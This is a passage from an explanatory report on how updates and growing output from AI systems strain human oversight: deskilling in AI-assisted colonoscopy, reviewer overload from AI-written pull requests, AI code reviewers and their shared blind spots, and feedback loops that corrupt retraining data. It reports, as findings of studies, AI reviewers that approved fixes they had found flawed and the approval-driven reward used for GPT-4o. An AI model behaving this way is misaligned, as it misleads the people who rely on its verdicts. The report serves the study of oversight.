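*e*<sub>new</sub> × (1 − *c*<sub>new</sub>) < *e*<sub>old</sub> × (1 − *c*<sub>old</sub>).

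With a 4% error rate, the update is worthwhile only if caseworkers catch more than half of the errors. If the new version's error rate were below 2%, the update would be worthwhile even if nobody checked the results. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that caseworkers never overrule a correct result.

The catch rate can fall even when staff are as careful as before. Suppose the old version made 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and caseworkers caught all the obvious ones and no others. An update that only removed 75 obvious errors would cut the catch rate from 80% to 20%, but the same 20 errors would escape. In the table, however, escaped errors rose by four. Either caseworkers missed errors they would once have caught, or the new version makes more errors of a kind they cannot see.

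The people checking claims will find it hard to notice that they now catch a smaller share of the sorter's errors. They found one error in every 12 or 13 claims under the old version and now find one in about 62. Those corrections suggest that the error rate fell by a factor of five, when it fell by a factor of two and a half. An office that counts only corrections will also overestimate the improvement, which is one reason to plant a known number of test errors.

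### Attention, trust and habit

When errors become rare, people have less reason to keep looking for them. Direct evidence on updates is limited, but experiments in medicine suggest that having or expecting help can change how people search. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI tool marked possible growths for them. In another, on breast X-rays, doctors detected significantly less when they expected computer support. These results don't show how attention changes when a tool people already use becomes more accurate. If caseworkers were also given more claims, they would have less time to check each one.

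People may also stay silent about errors they do notice. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that a professional who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer. An update with impressive test results could add to this pressure, because the caseworker would be objecting to a system that everyone has heard is better.

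Trust can also spread from easy cases to hard ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) models a user who makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, may revise the decision, and then learns whether they and the AI were right. After each case, the user rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, based on all cases so far. That single rating influences the next decision, even for a different kind of case.

Suppose that 90% of claims are simple and 10% are complicated.

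| Share the sorter gets right | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 99% | 99.9% |
| Complicated claims | 70% | 65% |
| All claims | 96.1% | 96.4% |

A caseworker who judges the sorter by its overall record would expect about four errors in 100 complicated claims. The old version made 30, and the new one makes 35. Because she sees fewer errors overall, she has no obvious reason to check complicated claims more closely. She would need to learn the sorter's accuracy separately for each kind of claim, but she sees complicated claims least often and waits longest to find out whether the sorter got them right.

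People may also lose the skill to do a task when a system does it for them. If caseworkers stop assessing simple claims, they may find it harder to notice when the sorter gets one wrong, and to take over when it is out of service. The most informative test so far comes from medicine, because doctors there examined patients both with and without AI.

### What happened when doctors worked without their AI

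In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The equipment then turned the tool on or off according to the date.

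Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while doctors got used to it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

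There are several reasons to doubt that this result shows doctors had lost skill, although many readers took it that way, and the paper discusses most of these reasons. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that doctors could have found less simply because they were busier or more tired. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could have shown whether they were hurrying. The patients had changed too. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the group was also slightly younger, which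 should have lowered it.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it and 28.4% before the tool arrived. An earlier randomised trial had found that this tool raises detection by about a fifth. Raising the original 28.4% by a fifth would give 34%. Raising 22.4% by a fifth gives about 27%, which is much closer to the actual figure. This suggests that detection fell on days with and without AI, and that the AI made up about half of the loss when it was used. A change in the doctors could explain that pattern, but so could heavier workloads or different patients.

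Lost skill is also an odd explanation for such a quick decline. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and they still did almost half of their examinations in the later period without AI. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing a green box around a growth might scan the screen less thoroughly when no box will appear, but still be able to find the growth when she concentrates.

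*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

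| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool. Neither group differed significantly from its starting level after the tool was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A lasting loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for that group is less certain.

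Pedersen and colleagues propose that both findings may be right. The Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on the tool could lower doctors' unaided performance while they alternate, and the effect could fade after they stop. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

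A longer study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations at one Japanese centre over three years, with AI in half of the rooms. The study included 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the tool. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six people.

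On present evidence, doctors may rely on the tool while they have it, but there is little sign that they permanently lose skill. How much this matters depends on how often they have to work without it. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised comparison in US veterans' hospitals, where adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received AI and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. A hospital that always uses the tool can gain overall even if unaided detection declines a little. The decline would show during an outage, after a return to manual work, or with a kind of growth that the tool misses.

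### When users have adapted to the old behaviour

People also build routines around a system's strengths and style. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the choices in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer tone and others because they had organised their work around the model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

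It was also harder for users to learn when GPT-5 would make mistakes. ChatGPT now switched automatically between a quick model and a slower one that reasoned for longer, and Altman said a fault in this switch had made GPT-5 seem less capable on the first day. A user who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the new model was bad at that task, the switch had picked the wrong model or the switch was broken, and each of these calls for a different precaution.

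The protests are good evidence that people had adapted to GPT-4o, but weak evidence about how well they caught errors. They show that users were disappointed, but nobody counted the errors users missed before and after the switch. Some users may have checked the unfamiliar model more carefully. Users who are annoyed by a change at least know that something is different, while a smooth update with the same tone and layout gives them no such warning.

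### Cautious updates, notices and explanations

In *Update and adapt cautiously*, one of its guidelines for designing AI products, Microsoft advises developers to limit disruptive changes. It recommends that they consider how large and frequent the changes are, study how the changes will affect users, and avoid new errors on tasks the system previously did well. It also recommends software for checking compatibility between versions. The advice fits the game with Marvin well, but that isn't independent confirmation, since several of Bansal's co-authors worked at Microsoft Research.

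An office that rejects every incompatible update misses the fixes those updates contain. An alternative is for developers to release the better model and help people adjust to it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that good explanations of what has changed could make a partly compatible update acceptable, though they did not test this in their game.

Evidence for the reply is mixed. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which even a bare notice that the model had changed could help repair trust after failures. But repairing trust doesn't necessarily improve oversight. If caseworkers already trust the sorter too much, a reassuring notice could lead them to catch fewer errors, particularly if they take "updated" to mean "improved". Explanations can mislead in the same way. Research by Wang and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that when explanations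 change between versions, people's impressions of accuracy and consistency change with them. *The Belief Update Gate* cites a stronger warning from He and colleagues that smooth conversations meant to help people understand an AI's advice can increase over-reliance.

A useful notice has to be specific enough to show caseworkers where to look. For example, the office could write "the new version makes more mistakes on claims with foreign pensions, so read those in full" rather than "the sorter has been improved." To be this specific, the office has to compare the two versions claim by claim and look for what the new errors have in common. Sometimes it will find no pattern that a person could remember, and then it can only ask caseworkers to take more care with every claim, which is hard to sustain.

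Practicing without the system may help when people miss errors through habit or lost skill. In a commentary on the Polish study, Omer Ahmad of University College London recommends regular sessions without AI, along with training and performance monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. The benefits office could have caseworkers assess some claims before seeing the sorter's score. This would maintain their skill at judging claims and show them where they disagree with the new version. But the Polish doctors still did almost half their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so regular practice alone may not be enough.

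## What happens to reviewers when a change produces more work to check?

A change that speeds up one step gives more work to whoever handles the next. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office write 100 decision letters a week and a supervisor spends 20 minutes checking each one, or about 33 hours in total. The office then introduces a model that drafts the letters, and the caseworkers produce 209 a week. Checking these as carefully as before would take about 70 hours. If the supervisor still has only 33 hours, each letter gets less than 10 minutes.

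Each item can also become harder to check. Most of the evidence comes from software, where developers review each other's proposed code changes, called pull requests. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers often found the purpose of AI-generated pull requests unclear. They also said that larger and more numerous pull requests strained their attention, so reviews became shallow or didn't happen. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

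The errors may also be harder to see. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, cite earlier research showing that AI-generated code can pass functional tests and still contain security weaknesses. But developers surveyed for *Level Up!* reported no significant change in the avoidable quality problems that code authors left for reviewers, so the extra work doesn't necessarily come from carelessness.

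### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineering productivity with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The paper's main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is smaller, at about 1.5 times, because other things at the company changed too.

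The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. That doubled the load per reviewer, and the company relied more on automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
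| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests after the change, but more than twice as many in total. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, and He and colleagues did not measure reading time. They found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. AI-authored pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of revision.

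Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with commented reviews took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered sooner because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

### What a flat revert rate shows

A revert undoes an earlier change, so a jump in reverts would suggest that more bad code was getting through. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden, obvious drop in quality.

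Reverts are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed. A revert happens only if someone finds a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Security weaknesses and code that is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert.

Rapid growth in pull requests can also make the revert rate look better than it is. Suppose 2% of pull requests eventually have to be reverted, but the faults take six months to surface. At the company's average rate of growth, monthly volume would have risen by about 65% by then. The reverts would make up only 1.2% of current pull requests, even though the code was no better. The actual number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, more slowly than the number of pull requests.

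The merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted into the main code, is even less informative. He et al. call it essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Automated review had also replaced some human review, so the earlier and later rates don't measure quite the same thing.

### Does review explain why so little more software ships?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The combined use of three generations of tools raised commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, pull requests by about 150%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

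Their explanation is that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and that more of one cannot easily replace the other. If output at one stage is multiplied by *A*, output at the next is multiplied by

[θ*A*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage before it, and σ measures how easily that earlier output can replace human effort. The researchers fitted the formula to data on autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and the formula predicts that this would multiply files changed by 1.55, close to the measured 1.51. If human effort at that stage stayed fixed, even unlimited code would multiply files changed by no more than 1.59.

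Review is only one of the human stages that could hold releases back. With autocomplete, lines of code rose by 228% but pull requests created rose by only 11%, and most of the gain was therefore lost before formal review. Releases rose by 10%, so review could explain little of the difference. With AI agents that work alongside a developer, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. Review could account for some of that gap, but so could testing, release planning or a lack of demand for new versions. Counting releases also misses any growth in their contents, since a team that ships once a month may put twice as much into each release. Demirer and colleagues describe their model as highly stylized and its results as suggestive.

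### When a threshold changes the number of alarms

Hospital monitors are a useful comparison because changing an alarm threshold immediately changes how many alarms staff have to handle. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 participants using default thresholds with 15 using thresholds adjusted to the patients' conditions. The adjusted settings produced fewer alarms and a significantly higher response rate. Across all 30 participants, those who perceived a higher workload tended to have lower response rates. The correlation was −0.54, so workload statistically accounted for 29% of the variation in response rate. The study was small, and part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups.

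*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of 48 studies, found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

A higher response rate doesn't guarantee better care, because the new threshold may also remove alarms that matter. Suppose a ward has 100 alarms, 20 of them important, and staff answer half of each kind, including 10 important ones. A new threshold removes 60 alarms, and staff answer 90% of the remaining 40. If the threshold removed 5 important alarms, staff now answer 13 or 14 important ones. If it removed 10, they answer only 9.

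*Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* includes a scenario analysis that applied new blood pressure thresholds to old measurements to estimate how much work nurses would save. The analysis assumed that alerts staff would have handled administratively had no clinical impact on patients. A hospital would need to check that assumption before relying on the estimate.

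### Reducing the load and what each method can miss

One option is to have someone screen the items before they reach the main reviewers. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes technicians who checked each alert first and dismissed about half. This saved the nurses a lot of work, but the number dismissed doesn't show how many of those patients needed attention. Rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts would give a rough estimate.

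The supervisor at the benefits office could instead concentrate on the riskiest letters. In her 33 hours, she has time to read 100 of the 209 properly. She might choose the 70 that look riskiest and 30 at random from the other 139. If 20 letters contain errors and 12 of those are in the risky group, she can catch all 12 and, on average, one or two of the remaining eight. About six errors still go out. She finds fewer errors per letter in the random group, but she can use it to estimate how many errors are in the letters she skips.

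This depends on a good measure of risk, which may be hard to find after an update. In the tests by Sheng and Lu described earlier, the riskiest 10% of cases contained only about 30% of the newly broken ones. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance what can skip human review, and monitoring what people no longer see.

An organisation can also limit the incoming work. The office could cap the letters at 100 a week and accept that it will not use all of the model's speed. The software project cURL went further in January 2026 and ended its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. According to Xu and colleagues, poor AI-generated reports had taken up much of its maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings. Ending the rewards removes a reason to send any report, including a good one.

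Automated first review, the most obvious remedy, can increase reviewers' work. Xu and colleagues compared maintainers (the people who look after software projects) who had begun using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with maintainers who had not yet adopted it. The adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments per pull request. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below those in the comparison group. Submissions from bots, mostly simple programs that follow fixed rules, kept rising.

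The AI review tool may have encouraged people to submit more pull requests because they expected quick feedback. But maintainers chose when to adopt it, and some may have adopted it because they expected to be busy. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with the AI review than without it, while pull requests from bots merged more slowly.

An automated reviewer can also notice an error and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave AI models plausible but incorrect software fixes to review. One model, Haiku at its high effort setting, accepted 28 of them. In 16 of those reviews it had named the defect, which a team reading only the verdict would have missed. Across the experiment, AI reviewers also rejected correct fixes 27 times, and in 18 of those cases they had found a real defect that was also in the official fix.

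*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI reviews at a large research conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share training data and other influences, so their errors are likely to overlap. Suppose the author model and the reviewer each miss 20% of the author model's errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the errors get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 20% do.

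Models do not usually miss every flaw in the code they wrote. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for flaws in 89 programs that the same models had written and that had proven security flaws. The models recognised 70 of the programs as vulnerable and missed 19, so they evidently had security knowledge that they did not apply when writing. Every program in this test was flawed, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms about sound code.

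A reviewer from another company is only sometimes better. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then inspected each solution, without running it, and could rewrite it.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
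| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own work considerably when reviewing it, so it must have caught some mistakes it had missed as the author. When it reviewed Claude's work, it fixed 3 solutions and broke 13. Codex was both the weaker author and the worse reviewer, so which model reviewed the other's work mattered more than having two different models. A reviewer that could only comment would have done less damage if someone checked its comments before acting on them.

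Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from mixing models. In a test with 150 planted errors, two reviews by the author model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the author model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also could not verify the original records of the same-model reviews.

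Adding AI reviewers may bring less variety of criticism than adding people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. It is harder to tell how much this matters in everyday software work because public records rarely show which models wrote and reviewed a piece of code, as *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes. An organisation can test this on its own work by planting known errors and checking which ones each combination of reviewers misses.

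## How can a change spoil the data used to judge and retrain the system?

The benefits office judges its sorter on records of past claims and retrains it on them once a year, but the sorter helped produce those records. Its scores determined which claims received a full review, caseworkers saw its suggestions before recording their decisions, and the files contain its summaries. A production change that alters the scores, suggestions or summaries therefore also alters the records used to judge later changes, and the office can mistake a good update for a bad one or the reverse.

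### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn doctors about patients who are likely to develop a dangerous complication. The model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 20% of those flagged develop the complication. The hospital then starts giving every flagged patient a preventive treatment that halves the risk.

| | Before the change | After the change |
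|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 1,000 flagged patients | 200 | 100 |
| Complications among the other 9,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who have the complication) | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (share of complications that the model flagged) | 67% | 50% |

The model flags the same kinds of patients as before, and the warnings now prevent 100 complications. Yet both measures have fallen, because a flagged patient who stays well counts as a false alarm even if treatment kept her well. A manager who saw only these figures might withdraw the model.

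Retraining on this misleading result can harm patients. If the hospital retrains on the latest year alone, the new model estimates these patients' risk at 10%. With a cut-off of 15%, it stops flagging them, so they no longer get the treatment and 200 of them have the complication. The next retraining restores the warnings, and the cycle repeats.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) drew attention to this problem in medicine. The more a model helps, the faster it appears to get worse. A model that detects a disease the patient already has is less directly affected, because later treatment cannot change whether the patient had it.

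### What simulations on hospital records found

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test, a simulation on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers set each model to catch 90% of the outcomes it was built to predict, then measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.

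These losses are relative. In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), the largest was a fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. It occurred when doctors' responses prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted.

Another assumption may account for much of this loss, which is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe. If 10% of patients die, 10,000 admissions at these settings would include about 45 prevented deaths and 40 added ones. The added deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more such patients. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining does harm even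 without neglect, but their main results include neglect. They also evaluated the retrained model on the altered outcomes, so part of the measured loss may come from the test data rather than the model.

The kidney warnings also spoiled the data for a model that predicts death. A kidney injury can lead to death, so a warning that prevents the injury may prevent the death too. In the New York data, 404 of 1,074 deaths had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and a death model trained on the altered records had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. The team building the death model might not know that the kidney model existed.

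Two models in use at the same time can interfere with each other even if neither is retrained. If doctors act on one model's warning, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. With doctors following 75% of the warnings, accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for a kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for a model predicting death, counting outdated predictions as wrong.

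### When a warning brings about the outcome

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may offer comfort care instead of treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The prediction then appears correct in the records.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. Without this loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996–97 and never updated. With the loop, and with doctors who always trusted the model, the old model did better than the updated one.

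In another test, false alarms kept increasing while the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk, stayed stable. The model still put patients in roughly the right order, but it scored more of those who would have survived above the cut-off. A team that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Updates that used only the newest records did the most damage, and including the original training data slowed it.

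Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. About 100 of 1,000 patients die, and a 20% false-positive rate among the other 900 produces 180 false alarms. If doctors trust every alarm, recorded deaths jump to 280 in the first round, which any hospital would notice. In the simulation, false alarms rose much more slowly when doctors were less trusting.

A feedback loop that affects few patients could last longer. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on older records estimates a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial-lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After several such deaths, a retrained model estimates an even lower chance of survival for the next similar patient.

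The model in this example would look accurate throughout. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when a model can harm patients without losing accuracy. It also finds that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping. Changes in accuracy, or the lack of them, therefore do not prove whether a model is safe or has failed.

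There is little direct evidence from systems in real use. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that standard evaluations can give paradoxical results if they ignore the effect of warning systems already in place. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used nationally at US veterans' hospitals whose precision fell over time as its false positives increased. Successful treatment and ordinary drift would both produce that pattern.

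### Why a fair model can look unfair after release

The same mechanism can make a model's error rates differ between groups. Suppose the hospital's model flags 300 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 120 of the flagged patients and 30 of the others would have the complication without treatment. The hospital then begins offering flagged patients a treatment that halves their risk, but only those in group A live close enough to attend.

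| | Both groups, before treatment | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 21% | 26% | 21% |

The model now appears to serve group A worse, although only group A benefited. An auditor might ask for a correction in favour of group A, when the actual unfairness is that group B cannot get the treatment.

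Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, prove the general result. A person's recorded risk depends on the chance of treatment, π, as follows:

recorded risk = (1 − π) × risk without treatment + π × risk with treatment.

Flagged patients have a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. If the share of flagged patients who are treated (π) rises from 0 to 1 in group A, their recorded risk therefore falls from 40% to 20%. Every measure that uses outcomes can then change, including precision and both error rates. The share of people flagged depends only on the model and its inputs. If the model and the population stay the same, that share cannot change, and two groups with equal shares will still have equal shares.

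In the case described earlier, illness became more common in one group, but the model's error rates stayed fixed because sick and healthy people kept the same patterns in their data. Treating flagged patients, by contrast, changes those patterns, because it moves high-scoring people from the sick to the healthy.

Mishler and Dalmasso also simulated loan applications in which one score was purely random, so it was equally useless for both sexes. Lenders then approved more loans for high-scoring applicants of one sex, and the loans helped those applicants buy homes. The score began to predict home ownership for that sex, which lowered its error rates for them and created a gap between the sexes. Both of the paper's simulations are deliberately simple, so they show that such gaps can arise but not how large they are in practice.

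The paper recommends comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention, known as counterfactual outcomes. In the hospital example, this gives a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups, before and after. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so the hospital has to estimate it.

### Errors that nobody looks for

As in the feedback loop described earlier, the benefits office misses most of the sorter's errors on the fast track because it checks those claims only briefly. Suppose the sorter makes 800 errors a month among 20,000 fast-track claims, and the ten-minute check finds a quarter of them. Full review of the other 20,000 claims finds 1,800 of 2,000 errors. The real error rate is 4% on the fast track and 10% on the other claims, but the office records 1% and 9%.

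The office then cuts the fast-track check to four minutes, and caseworkers find only 80 of the 800 errors. The recorded error rate falls to 0.4%, although the sorter is no better than before.

Selective checking can also make small differences grow. Adam and colleagues describe an analysis by Ensign and colleagues of a predictive policing model that sent police to areas in proportion to the crimes already discovered there. If one area had even slightly more crime, it eventually received all the police.

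The benefits office's inspections can produce the same effect. Suppose 10% of claims in one town are wrong and 11% in another. The office starts by inspecting both towns equally, then divides each month's inspections in proportion to the errors found the month before. The ratio of the second town's inspections to the first's grows by a factor of 1.1 each month, so after two years the second town receives about 91% of the inspections.

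### When people copy the system's answer

To build a test set, the office asks caseworkers to label old claims with the correct outcome. Showing them the sorter's suggestions can save time, but their labels may then repeat the sorter's mistakes. Suppose the sorter is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and caseworkers correct only 60 of these errors. The sorter then matches the labels on 940 claims and appears 94% accurate instead of 90%.

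If a new version fixes exactly those 40 errors, its real accuracy is 94%. But it scores 90% because the labels count the 40 corrected answers as wrong, so an office that trusted these scores would reject the better version.

People have copied suggestions in experiments. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested grades for breast X-rays that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

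Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions from language models affect people labelling data. The study collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 people, on subjective tasks with more than one reasonable answer. The suggestions did not make people faster, though they felt more confident. People often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall mix of labels. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate language models, the models scored significantly higher than they did against labels made without suggestions.

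A model's suggestions may do less damage where the right answer is clear and a labeller can check it quickly. They can also correct labellers' mistakes, so showing that higher agreement between people and a model comes from copying requires a comparison with labels that people made without seeing the model's answer. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o created a related problem, because users' approval was used both to train the model and to help judge it.

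### When generated text becomes training data

The sorter's summaries go into claimants' files, and the office may later train a new model on those files. If each new model mentions an unusual circumstance in only 70% of the cases where its training records mention it, 1,000 mentions become 700, then 490, then 343. An average quality score may barely change, because the common details survive.

Researchers call the extreme form of this process model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on text generated by their predecessors. The models lost rare material first and got worse over the generations. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

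In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the worst results depend on throwing the old data away. In their simplest mathematical model, replacing all the data each time multiplies the original error by the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large. If new data join the old, each generation adds less than the one before:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55.

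The total never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. In experiments with models of text, images and molecules, keeping the earlier data also prevented collapse.

A bounded error may still be too large. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) argues from a mathematical model that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But developers also filter generated text and use it deliberately to improve models, so it is not always harmful. For the benefits office, runaway collapse is unlikely as long as it keeps the original claims. The summaries are more likely to lose rare details, which staff can check for by comparing a sample of summaries with the claims.

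### Ways to keep usable data, and what they cost

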